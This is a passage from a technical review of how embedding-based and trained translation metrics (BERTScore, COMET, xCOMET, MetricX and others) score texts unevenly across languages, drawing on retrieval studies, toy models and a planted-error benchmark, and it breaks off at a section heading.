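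Splitting a word into pieces changes BERTScore directly, because each piece counts as one token in the average. In the reference "in Kopřivnice", the name has half the weight in recall if it is a single token and five-sixths if the tokeniser cuts it into five. Splitting may also make a sentence embedding vague, if the embedding averages over many pieces like "iv" that carry little meaning.

Some evidence supports this, most of it indirect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines the direction inside a chat model that corresponds to its role as an assistant, and compares that direction between English and other languages. Languages that needed more tokens per character tended to have a lower cosine with English (a correlation of −0.875). Part of that link remained after controlling for each language's share of web text, which also mattered independently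 of tokens per character. The study measured a single direction in a model, not the similarity of answers, so it supports the mechanism more than any particular effect on scores.

In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) test something closer to what a metric does. People had rated how related a word's meanings were in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They checked how well the cosine between the word's two vectors predicted these ratings, using 24 networks in English and Spanish. Multilingual networks predicted the ratings less well than monolingual ones of the same family. They also split words into more pieces, and more splitting went with poorer predictions. But these results are correlations from two high-resource languages, and the multilingual networks did worse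 in English as well as Spanish.

### The part of an embedding that encodes the language

It is usually easy to identify a text's language from its embedding, although ideally the embedding would hold only the meaning. *LAWDR* (2021) reports that a classifier could do this for sentences with 93% to 97% accuracy for each of three networks. *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) explains that texts in one language cluster together even when their topics differ, because their vectors share components that represent the language.

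A toy model shows what this does to a score. It is purely illustrative, and the weight of 0.5 is arbitrary. Let each embedding be the sum of a meaning vector m and half a language vector l:

e = m + 0.5 × l

All the m and l vectors have length 1. Language vectors are at right angles to all meaning vectors and to each other. Each embedding then has a squared length of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the cosine of two embeddings is

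(meaning similarity + 0.25 if the languages match) / 1.25

| Reference | Reply | Meaning similarity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| English | Czech | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| English | English | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Czech | Czech | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Czech | English | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Against an English reference, a perfect Czech answer scores 0.80 and a flawed English answer scores 0.84. Any English answer with a meaning similarity above 0.75 would beat the perfect Czech one. The metric therefore favours English when replies in ten languages are scored against one set of English references. The fourth and fifth rows show that the advantage belongs to the language of the reference, so English answers would be at a disadvantage if all the references were Czech. If each language has its own references, all the answers get the same advantage and it no longer affects the comparison.

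Real networks can show a strong preference of this kind. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a search collection of 488 passages, each in the same ten languages, and ran 900 Chinese questions against it with a widely used embedding model, multilingual-e5-large. They took the top 20 results for each question and removed the correct passages in every language, leaving the wrong passages that the model had ranked highly. On average, 17 of the 20 were wrong passages in Chinese. Wrong English passages appeared 0.001 times per question, or about once in the whole experiment. Every passage existed in all ten languages, so differences in topic can't explain this.

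The preference isn't always symmetrical. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) used the embedding model LaBSE to compare questions with the documents that models cited in their answers. Documents in the question's language scored higher when that language wasn't English, but for English questions it made no significant difference whether the document was in English. Reimers and Gurevych also tested for what they call language bias, and found it in LaBSE and in an older model, LASER, but not to a significant degree in their own network. The size of the language component therefore depends on the network's training, and an evaluator can't assume a weight of 0.5 or any other value.

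A preference for English itself, as opposed to the language of the reference, is harder to isolate with text alone. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) gives models an image with a correct caption in one language and an incorrect one in English, so there is no reference text whose language could match. On average, the models preferred the incorrect English caption, and the pattern was much the same when the instructions were in French. Models did worst on Azerbaijani. The preference ranged from strong in Google's Gemma 3 to nearly absent in Qwen 3, a Chinese model. Dual encoders, the models in the study most similar to cosine metrics, embed the image and the caption separately and compare the two vectors. They showed less of the preference than the language models did, but a real preference for English is still possible in an embedding comparison.

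Evaluators can try to remove the language component. The simplest way is centring, in which the program subtracts the average vector of a language from every text in it. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) found that this works reasonably well, provided that one knows which language each text is in. In the toy model it works perfectly. Real embeddings are messier:

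- The language is not a single direction. *LAWDR* had to remove between 32 and 256 components, depending on the network, before the classifier's accuracy fell to between 52% and 56%.
- Meaning and language are hard to pull apart. Ki, Park and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Semantic Leakage in Cross-lingual Embeddings via Orthogonality Constraint*, studied methods that rebuild an embedding as a meaning part plus a language part, much like the toy model, and found that a good deal of language information still ended up in the meaning part.
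- The repair helps some languages far more than others. Kim and colleagues' method doubled the quality of the ranking for Chinese questions, from 0.34 to 0.69 on a scale that ends at 1, but for Russian it went from 0.274 to 0.277.

Replies that mix languages are also difficult because there is no single average to subtract. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied questions such as "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", which puts the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice* in an English sentence. The models' internal representation of such a question was closer to that of its all-English version. When an English title was put in a Korean sentence, the representation moved towards that of the all-Korean version.

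The toy model also subtracts the same amount for every pair of languages, but Ki and colleagues found that the average LaBSE similarity between English sentences and their translations ranged from 0.91 for Arabic to 0.18 for Aymara, an Andean language with little training text.

### The narrow cone

If vectors spread evenly in all directions, two random texts would have a cosine near zero. In many networks, the vectors instead crowd into a narrow cone, as Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) describe in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, so even unrelated texts score as similar. Park and colleagues warn that this makes raw cosines from different models hard to compare. They correct for it with BERTScore's rescaling formula, using the average cosine between random pairs of questions as the baseline.

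The cone can be narrower in some languages. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) averaged the cosines of random pairs of Wikipedia sentences within each of six languages. The third network in the table, multilingual S-BERT, is a version of XLM-R trained to produce sentence embeddings.

| Network | English | Spanish | Turkish | Arabic | Sundanese | Swahili |
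|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

For XLM-R, raw cosine is useless in every language, mostly because one of its several hundred dimensions has a huge value in every sentence. In the other two networks, unrelated sentences look more alike in languages with less training text. This pattern is rough, since Sundanese has less text than Swahili but its unrelated sentences score lower, which Hämmerl and colleagues suspect is due to data quality or word-splitting. Still, an irrelevant Swahili answer would get around 0.59 from multilingual S-BERT, while an irrelevant English one would get 0.17.

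Rajaee and Pilehvar got a different result for the same six languages. In multilingual BERT, the average cosine between random tokens was between 0.24 and 0.27 in each language. The two studies used slightly different versions of the network, but averaging tokens into sentence embeddings could also account for much of the gap. Suppose a quarter of each token's squared length comes from a component that all tokens share, and the rest is independent. Random tokens then have a cosine of 0.25. Averaging ten tokens keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest to a tenth, so the cosine of two unrelated sentences rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.075) = 0.77. With twenty tokens it would be 0.87. Tokens in a real sentence aren't independent, so these figures are too high, but they show how splitting words into more tokens could narrow the cone for sentence embeddings without affecting single tokens. BERTScore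 compares tokens, so Rajaee and Pilehvar's more even numbers are probably the better guide for it.

Researchers also disagree about whether word vectors lie in a narrower cone in multilingual networks than in monolingual ones. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) reports that multilingual BERT gives random words higher similarities than monolingual models do. Rajaee and Pilehvar found the reverse for English, with a similarity of 0.24 for the multilingual model and 0.34 for the monolingual one. The two studies sampled different words, which may explain the disagreement.

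### Why the direction of the bias is an open question

A network that handles English best won't necessarily give English the highest scores. In a language it handles poorly, it may place two correct wordings of an answer far apart, which lowers scores for good answers, or fail to tell different answers apart, which raises scores for bad ones. The original English BERT is an extreme case because, as Reimers and Gurevych note, it replaces words in non-Latin alphabets with a single "unknown" token. Two Ukrainian answers with the same number of words would become identical inputs and get a cosine of 1, regardless of their content.

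Which error has the larger effect also depends on the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one 0.30 in English, and that they score 0.80 and 0.60 in a language the network handles badly.

| Share of answers correct | English, raw | Other language, raw | English, rescaled | Other language, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
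| 90% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The raw scores favour the other language when models are mediocre and English when they are good. The rescaled columns, which use the score of a wrong answer as the baseline, favour English in both rows. In this example, rescaling makes the direction of the bias consistent but doesn't remove the bias. Different numbers could give a different result, so evaluators have to measure the direction for each metric.

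### Related is not the same as correct

Even a network that treated all languages alike could give a wrong answer a high similarity score. Networks learn a word's vector from the words that appear around it, and Prague and Brno appear in much the same sentences because both are Czech cities with a mayor, a university and trams. Their vectors are therefore close, so an answer that names Brno can score well when the correct answer is Prague.

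The problem gets worse in full sentences. If the reference is "The Tatra factory is in Kopřivnice", the wrong reply "The Tatra factory is in Brno" gets a BERTScore of 5.8 / 6 = 0.97, assuming that each word is one token, the five identical words score 1 and the two towns have a cosine of 0.8. The correct one-word reply "Kopřivnice" has perfect precision, but if the other five reference words have a cosine of only 0.5 with it, its recall is 0.58 and its F1 is 0.74.

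Zhang and colleagues tested a similar weakness using pairs of questions with swapped words, such as one about flights from New York to Florida and another about flights from Florida to New York. They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore fell from 0.76 on ordinary question pairs to 0.685 on the swapped ones, while BLEU fell from 0.71 to 0.53. BERTScore held up much better than BLEU's word-counting, but it still got nearly a third of the comparisons wrong.

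Embedding similarity can also be high when one text leaves out important details. Reimers and Gurevych's network gives a high score to two sentences about the 2014 Youth Olympics in China, although one omits the dates and the city. That score is useful for finding related texts but misleading if the question was when the games took place. LaBSE and LASER are better at identifying exact translations, but their scores match human judgments of degrees of similarity less closely, and Reimers and Gurevych conclude that no single embedding suits every purpose. Trained metrics such as COMET also start from embeddings, but they learn from human ratings which differences matter.

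The two weaknesses can add up. If "Brno" has a meaning similarity of 0.8 to "Prague", like the flawed English answer in the toy model, this wrong answer would score 0.84 against the English reference "Prague", while the correct Czech answer "Praha" would score 0.80.

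## Measurements of embedding similarity on parallel texts

A sentence and its faithful translation mean the same thing, so an encoder, a network that turns texts into embeddings, should give them nearly identical vectors. Researchers can test this without asking anyone to rate answers, either by measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of translations or by pooling several language versions of a passage and checking which ranks highest for a question.

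### Twelve languages compared with English

Ki and colleagues used the encoder LaBSE to embed 1,000 English sentences and their translations in each of 12 languages. The table gives the average cosine for each language and the collection of translated sentences it was measured on.

| Language | Average cosine with English | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.91 | WikiMatrix |
| Romanian | 0.88 | WikiMatrix |
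| French | 0.86 | Europarl |
| Spanish | 0.86 | Europarl |
| Italian | 0.85 | Europarl |
| Portuguese | 0.84 | Europarl |
| German | 0.81 | Europarl |
| Chinese | 0.81 | WikiMatrix |
| Dutch | 0.80 | Europarl |
| Japanese | 0.69 | WikiMatrix |
| Guaraní | 0.25 | Tatoeba |
| Aymara | 0.18 | NLLB |

LaBSE's training data contained no Guaraní or Aymara, so the very low figures for these languages show how an encoder performs on languages it wasn't trained on. They are little evidence about low-resource languages that were in LaBSE's training data, and the table includes none of those.

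Among the other ten languages, scores do not follow the amount of training text. Ki and colleagues class Romanian as a medium-resource language, yet it scores higher than French, German and Chinese, while Japanese is high-resource and scores lowest. Closeness to English doesn't explain the order either, since Arabic scores highest despite its different script and grammar. An evaluator who scored translated answers against English references and accepted everything above 0.80 would pass the average Arabic translation and fail the average Japanese one.

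The sentences differ from language to language, though, and so does the quality of the translations. Europarl contains speeches from the European Parliament, and its six languages all score between 0.80 and 0.86. A program found the WikiMatrix sentence pairs in Wikipedia by matching embeddings, so some are not accurate translations. Its four languages range from 0.69 to 0.91, and bad pairs may explain part of the lower score for Japanese. Bad pairs could also have lowered the score for Aymara, because its sentences come from NLLB, another automatically matched collection. LASER also did badly on Aymara, even though its training included the language. Bad pairs are a less likely explanation for Guaraní, because its sentences come from Tatoeba, where volunteers wrote the translations.

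### The cosine gap

An average of 0.81 for German would mean little if unrelated English and German sentences scored 0.75. Idris and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline. They embedded 1,012 sentences that exist in 12 African languages, and for each pair of languages calculated

cosine gap = average cosine of true pairs − average cosine of all pairs

A true pair is a sentence and its own translation. "All pairs" matches every sentence in one language with every sentence in the other.

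A small example with invented numbers shows why the gap is more informative than the raw value. Three sentences and their translations make three true pairs and six mismatched ones.

| | True pairs | Mismatched pairs | Average of all nine | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Encoder B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Encoder A gives correct translations a much higher raw similarity score than encoder B does, but it scores wrong sentences almost as high. Encoder B separates the two clearly. BERTScore's rescaling corrects for the same problem by subtracting a baseline from the score and dividing the result by the distance between the baseline and 1.

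Idris and colleagues tested three encoders built for African languages. On average, a correct translation scored higher than a sentence picked at random by 0.035 with AfriBERTa, 0.010 with AfroXLM-R and only 0.004 with Serengeti. All three learned by filling in missing words, which doesn't train a network to give translations similar embeddings.

Higher raw cosines went with smaller gaps across all language pairs and all three encoders (correlation −0.72). That figure may mostly reflect differences between the encoders, and Idris and colleagues show how misleading such pooling can be. They trained each encoder to recognise names in one language and tested it in another. Within each encoder, a larger gap between the two languages went with better results (correlations of 0.37 to 0.60), but pooling the encoders, of which AfriBERTa had the largest gaps and the worst results, gave a correlation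 of −0.18.

An encoder's scores can separate true pairs from mismatched ones even when the gap is small. If every true pair scored 0.951 and every mismatched pair 0.947, the gap would be only 0.004, but every true pair would still score higher than every mismatched one. The share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language is the right translation had a correlation of only 0.20 with the gap, so an evaluator should look at both measures. The study did not test for a preference for English, which isn't one of its 12 languages.

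### Good translations with low scores

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested how AI models judge the same moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. They used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to translate posts from an English-language Reddit forum into Chinese. Two bilingual speakers read a random sample of the translations and confirmed that they preserved the meaning and moral framing. Yet across the 824 posts measured, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a post and its translation was only 0.71. The embeddings came from MiniLM, a small multilingual sentence-embedding network, although the paper calls it "mBERT".

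Li and colleagues also had three other systems translate the posts into Chinese and compared the results with DeepSeek's translations. The average cosine similarity was 0.87 for Google Translate, 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.90 for GLM-5. These averages were 0.16 to 0.18 higher than the average between DeepSeek's translations and the English originals. A cutoff of 0.70 would accept 98% of Google's translations when they are compared with DeepSeek's, but only 60% of DeepSeek's translations when they are compared with the English.

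Part of this drop comes from the translations rather than the encoder. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek for natural, colloquial text with cultural adaptation, so it changed some details. "Frenemy" became the Chinese slang term "plastic sister", and the two phrases have a cosine of 0.43. In another post, YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform, and the cosine between "YouTube clips" and "Xiaohongshu videos" is 0.57. This substitution makes no difference to a moral dilemma, but it would be an error in an answer to a factual question and would justify a low score.

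For 1,048 dilemmas that were originally in Chinese, the average cosine similarity with the English translation was 0.79. These dilemmas came from a different source and another model, Qwen3, translated them, so the result doesn't show that translating into English preserves more of the meaning.

### Which language version ranks first

If a search test's pool of passages contains the same passage in 12 languages, the copies differ only in language, apart from any translation flaws. Uma Roy and colleagues used this idea in *LAReQA* (2020), a test that counts every translation of the correct passage as equally correct.

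In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) kept the pool of parallel texts but recorded which copy scored highest. They tested 33 search models, most of which rank passages by their cosine similarity with the question. One of their collections, XQuAD, has 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions, all in 12 languages. For each question, they checked whether the copy in the question's language scored higher than the other 11. If language had no effect on the scores, that copy would rank first about 8% of the time.

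LaBSE did so for 24% of questions and multilingual-e5-large for 99.9%, so the effect of language depends heavily on the encoder. The next table shows three models by question language.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53% | 61% | 62% | 98% |
| jina-colbert-v2 | 90% | 64% | 93% | 67% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

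If a model favoured English, English questions would nearly always retrieve the English copy, and questions in other languages would often retrieve it too. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, however, English questions are the least likely of the 12 languages to retrieve the copy in their own language. With jina-colbert-v2, which compares token vectors much as BERTScore does, English questions often retrieve the English copy, but Chinese questions retrieve the Chinese copy even more often.

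Jang and colleagues also examined which languages the other choices were in, using a collection of passages in 122 languages. The chosen copy was often in a related language or one from the same region. For a question in a Slavic language, for example, it might be in another Slavic language. With jina-colbert-v2, many of the other choices were in East Asian languages.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the differences between models. The training data for multilingual-e5 paired questions with passages in the same language, while the data for Qwen3-Embedding also included pairs in different languages. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the training data.

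For someone searching the web, a preference for results in their own language is usually welcome, and Jang and colleagues treat it as useful.

### English, or the question's own language?

An English passage can rank above its French translation because it is in English or because it matches the question's language. Let s be the bonus a passage gets for being in the question's language, and let e be the bonus an English passage gets over a French one regardless of the question's language. The English version leads by s + e when the question is in English, and the French version leads by s − e when the question is in French. The average of the two leads is s, and half their difference is e, so a researcher needs questions in both languages to separate the two effects.

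Duran-Silva, Accuosto and Saggion, in *Scientific knowledge injection and multilingual alignment for concept-driven retrieval*, compared the query "nuclear energy" with 1,500 descriptions of research projects. Multilingual E5 gave the English descriptions higher cosines than the Catalan ones. Because the only query was in English, the model could be favoring English or favoring text in the same language as the query. The projects also came from different funders, so the English ones may have had more to do with nuclear energy.

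In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) used pools that contained each passage in English and in one other language, and asked questions in both languages. Their measure, Max@R, is the rank of the lower-ranked of the two correct copies, so a perfect result is 2. In the English and Chinese pool, the encoder multilingual-e5-base averaged 53 for English questions and 651 for Chinese ones, while bge-m3 averaged about 15 for both. Hong and colleagues attribute results like the 651 to a bias towards English, in which irrelevant English passages rank above the correct passage in the question's own language.

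Max@R can't establish this, because it does not record which copy ranked lower, and the results in *MLAIRE* suggest the opposite. Jang and colleagues tested the same encoder on the same questions there, and for every Chinese question the Chinese copy outscored all the others. The copy at rank 651 was therefore almost certainly the English one. It probably ranked below hundreds of irrelevant Chinese passages, since Kim and colleagues found that a larger version of this encoder filled its top results for Chinese questions with wrong Chinese passages. If anything, English was at a disadvantage here, although the encoder might also handle Chinese questions less well in general.

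Hong and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the encoder further on 2,800 English questions with passages in English and Chinese. The figure for Chinese questions fell from 651 to 23.

Evidence for a preference for English itself comes from Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*. They searched Wikipedia for answers to about 2,700 questions, translated the documents they found into a chosen language, and ranked them again. Their score for each question measures how far the translated documents rose in the ranking, as a percentage of the largest possible rise:

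score = 100 × Σ max(old rank − new rank, 0) / Σ (old rank − 1)

A document that falls in the ranking counts as zero, so even a random reshuffle would produce a positive score, and only the differences between languages are informative. For French questions, translating the documents into English gave a score of 47.2, compared with 43.2 for French (both with bge-m3). For Portuguese questions, English led by more, 46.6 to 39.2.

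Some of that lead may come from the translation program. Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the translator and only the top ten results. For Korean questions, Korean documents now led English ones by 47.2 to 42.6, whereas English had previously led by 43.5 to 41.2. For French questions, English documents still led.

A year later, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argued that the apparent preference for English mostly reflects where the evidence is. The questions came from an English collection, and the English Wikipedia held 73% of the passages known to contain the answers, compared with 1.4% for Japanese, the highest share among the six other languages they list. They used a regression to predict the earlier scores from factors such as the size of each language's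 Wikipedia and how often its documents appeared in the search results, then subtracted the predictions from those scores.

Applying the formulas for s and e to their results, averaged over three encoders, gives the figures below.

| English compared with | s, original | e, original | s, adjusted | e, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
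| Korean | 10.4 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Japanese | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.8 | −1.1 |

The preference for the question's own language hardly changes. The preference for English disappears for Chinese and Japanese but remains substantial for French and Spanish, so Park and colleagues' description of it as "largely a byproduct" of the evidence fits some languages better than others. They attribute what remains to the encoders' training data, which was 44% English for bge-m3.

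The adjustment may also remove too much. One factor in the regression is each language's share of the top 50 search results, which has a correlation above 0.99 with the original scores. An encoder that favoured English would put more English documents in the top 50, and the regression would then subtract part of the preference it was meant to isolate. A parallel pool avoids this problem because every passage is available in every language.

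*All Languages Matter* (2026) reports both preferences in rerankers, models that reorder the initial search results. With one of them, BGE-Reranker, about 60% of the documents were in English or the question's language. This share is open to the same doubt about where the relevant documents were.

Ranking documents also differs from grading answers. A search compares many passages, so a small bonus for matching the query's language can lift hundreds of wrong passages above the right one. A grader scores one answer against one reference, so the size of the bonus matters more than the rank it produces. As in the toy model, the bonus matters mostly when an evaluator scores answers in several languages against references in one language.

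### A finding that held across encoders

Embedding similarity can still support a conclusion about many languages if the comparison is well chosen. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether language models give less varied answers than people do. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each answered by about three people, and had 23 models answer every prompt 50 times, which produced 448,500 answers. They compared the similarity between two answers from the same model with the similarity between two people's answers to the same prompt.

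Davey and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more encoders because an encoder trained heavily on English might make texts in other languages look more alike. They also measured lexical overlap by dividing the number of distinct four-character sequences that two answers share by the number of distinct sequences in both answers combined.

| Measure | Same model | Different people | Difference | Languages where models were less varied |
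|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 | 13 of 13 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 13 of 13 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 | 13 of 13 |
| Shared four-character runs | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 13 of 13 |

The lexical check is the most convincing, because the three encoders could share a flaw. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, so Davey and colleagues also cut every answer to 500 characters. This barely changed the lexical difference, which was 0.138 after the cut.

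The finding is robust partly because it compares model answers with human answers in the same language. If an encoder makes all Polish texts look more alike, it raises the average similarity of both the model answers and the human answers, and the difference between them changes much less. For example, Davey and colleagues found that the similarity of the models' answers varied with how finely the models' tokenisers split a language, but the similarity of the human answers shifted in the same direction, so most of the effect cancelled out.

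The ranking of the languages was less stable. With OpenAI's encoder, the difference between models and people ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. Basque had the smallest difference on every measure. For the other 12 languages, the three encoders largely agreed on the order, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85, but the correlation with the lexical measure's order was only 0.38, which could easily be due to chance. The prompts also differed by language, so even a stable order might have reflected the topics people asked about.

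## Experiments with planted errors of equal severity

Parallel texts show whether a metric scores good translations consistently across languages, but the same metric can still score equally bad translations differently. Testing this requires translations that are equally bad in several languages. Real systems rarely produce them, and having experts rate enough output in every language would be very expensive. *XQ-MEval* instead takes good translations and adds a known amount of error to each.

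### Metrics trained on human ratings

Most of the metrics in the experiment are trained metrics, which learn to predict human ratings of translations. The ratings come mainly from WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. Its raters have used several methods over the years, including direct assessment and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In direct assessment, a person scores each translation from 0 to 100. In MQM, an expert marks the errors, and the translation loses 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

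COMET runs the source sentence, the translation and the reference through XLM-R, a multilingual network, and a final layer turns the resulting embeddings into a score. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023) describes several related and competing metrics. xCOMET was also trained to mark the errors in a translation, with MQM ratings used in the last stage of training. COMETKiwi uses only the source and the translation. BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference, and was trained first on other metrics' scores for corrupted sentences and then on WMT ratings.

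Google's MetricX scores run in the opposite direction. According to *MetricX-24* (2024), they range from 0 to 25 and, like an MQM penalty, go up as translations get worse. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that a version built on Gemma 3 gave better results on single translations, but the planted-error experiment used the 2023 version.

Trained metrics had beaten the older ones for several years, but in 2025 they did not, at least on single translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that chrF, BERTScore and a similar embedding metric outperformed the others when tested on a more varied set of languages and harder texts. They call the result surprising and have no full explanation. Li, Ali and colleagues, in *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions*, found that most of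 that year's metrics correlated below 0.4 with human ratings on 11 language pairs involving African languages.

### Building translations that are equally bad

The experiment starts with 102 English sentences and their human translations into German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Lao and Sinhala. OpenAI's GPT-4o made up to eight damaged versions of each translation, each with one major error. The error was either added information, an omission, a mistranslated phrase or a phrase left in English, and it appeared in either the first or the second half of the sentence.

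Native speakers then rejected versions in which the error didn't change the meaning or in which GPT-4o had altered other parts of the sentence. They kept 776 of at most 816 Chinese versions. Six of the languages had two reviewers each, who agreed in over 96% of cases, while Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had only one.

Finally, a program combined non-overlapping errors to make translations with one to five errors each. Under the MQM rules, three major errors carry a penalty of 15 points in any language. The researchers used nine metrics to score 102 randomly chosen translations for each language and number of errors, and repeated the draw ten times.

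One example is the sentence "He is skeptical about whether diabetes can be cured". COMET gives a score of 94 to a Chinese translation that mistranslates "diabetes" as "a cold", and 86 to a German translation with the same mistake.

### Scores at the same number of errors

The table gives the average scores for translations with five errors. For MetricX, lower is better.

| Language | spBLEU | chrF++ | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX |
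|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 48.0 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| French | 48.6 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 30.0 | 8.4 |
| Spanish | 46.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 37.8 | 7.3 |
| Chinese | 45.2 | 41.7 | 75.1 | 37.7 | 6.9 |
| Japanese | 35.8 | 44.4 | 77.1 | 31.9 | 6.0 |
| Indonesian | 45.0 | 67.5 | 77.4 | 36.2 | 7.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.6 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 36.5 | 9.7 |
| Lao | 48.2 | 57.4 | 71.2 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Sinhala | 53.3 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 20.3 | 9.8 |

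xCOMET gives German 55.0, Chinese 37.7 and Japanese 31.9 when each has five errors. A separate check with five draws gave 56.7, 36.7 and 32.5, so sampling does not explain the gaps. German with five errors also scores higher than Sinhala with two (52.4).

COMET ranks the two languages in the opposite order. Sinhala gets its highest score and German its lowest, and Sinhala with five errors scores higher than German with three (79.6 to 75.8).

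The two metrics scored translations from the same pool but put German at opposite ends of their rankings, so at least one of them must score the languages on different scales. This holds even if the planted errors were not equally serious. The reviewers checked that each error changed the meaning, but nobody checked that a major error in German was as serious as a major error in Sinhala. If GPT-4o had planted milder errors in German, both metrics should have given German high scores.

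The results do not show a general preference for high-resource languages either. MQM ratings for training exist for German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, all high-resource, but not for the other four languages. At five errors, xCOMET averages 38.5 for the languages with ratings and 28.5 for those without, and MetricX also favours the first group (6.5 to 9.3, where lower is better). COMET and BLEURT favour the second group, by 75.9 to 69.6 and 58.0 to 47.2 respectively. xCOMET and MetricX were both trained on MQM ratings in their final stage, which may be why they favour the languages that have them, but nine languages are too few to confirm this.

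The researchers also tried GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that makes a large language model mark errors as an MQM expert would. Its scores also differed between equally damaged Chinese, Spanish and Japanese translations.

### How much variation is a lot?

*XQ-MEval* summarises the differences with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the nine language averages divided by their mean:

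CV = 100% × σ / μ

A metric that scored all languages alike would have a CV of zero. The first two columns of figures below give the published CVs. The last three, calculated from the published averages, give the standard deviation across languages at three errors, the average number of points a translation loses for each further error, and the standard deviation divided by that loss.

| Metric | CV, one error | CV, five errors | Spread in points | Cost of an error | Spread in errors |
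|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 1.5% | 10.0% | 3.1 | 9.3 | 0.34 |
| chrF++ | 7.6% | 16.2% | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 1.6% | 13.8% | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.61 |
| COMET | 2.5% | 7.6% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| xCOMET | 10.0% | 28.7% | 10.8 | 11.6 | 0.93 |
| MetricX | 22.8% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.7 | 5.2 | 0.33 |

Measured by the coefficient of variation (CV), which divides the spread of scores by their mean, xCOMET is about four times as uneven across languages as COMET. But xCOMET's mean falls from 80 with one error to 34 with five because its scores cover much more of the scale, and the smaller mean makes its CV larger. In points, xCOMET's spread across languages grew only from 8.0 to 9.8, while COMET's more than doubled, from 2.2 to 5.5.

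The CV also depends on whether high or low scores are better. MetricX has a CV of 22.8% at one error because good translations score near zero, which makes the mean small. Subtracting every MetricX score from 25 would only reverse the scale, but the CV would then be 2.5% at one error and 10.9% at five, close to spBLEU's.

Dividing the spread by the drop in score that an error causes avoids both problems. On this measure COMET, xCOMET and MetricX are equally uneven. For each, the typical difference between languages is nearly as large as the drop from one major error. chrF++ is the most uneven of the seven metrics because its Chinese and Japanese scores are far below its scores for the other languages. Words in Chinese and Japanese are often only one or two characters long, so changing one word probably disrupts a larger share of the character sequences that chrF++ counts.

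spBLEU does well, but this is an easy test for it. Every damaged translation is an edited copy of the reference, so whatever GPT-4o left alone still matches exactly. spBLEU never meets a correct answer with different wording or a different word ending, which is where lexical metrics fail in Czech or Turkish. Its low score for Japanese may also just mean that the planted errors took up more of the Japanese sentences.

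The five-error results are less reliable than the others because they may come from somewhat different sentences in each language. Short sentences have no room for five separate errors, and the dataset has 558 five-error versions in Lao but only 198 in French.

### Putting the languages on one scale

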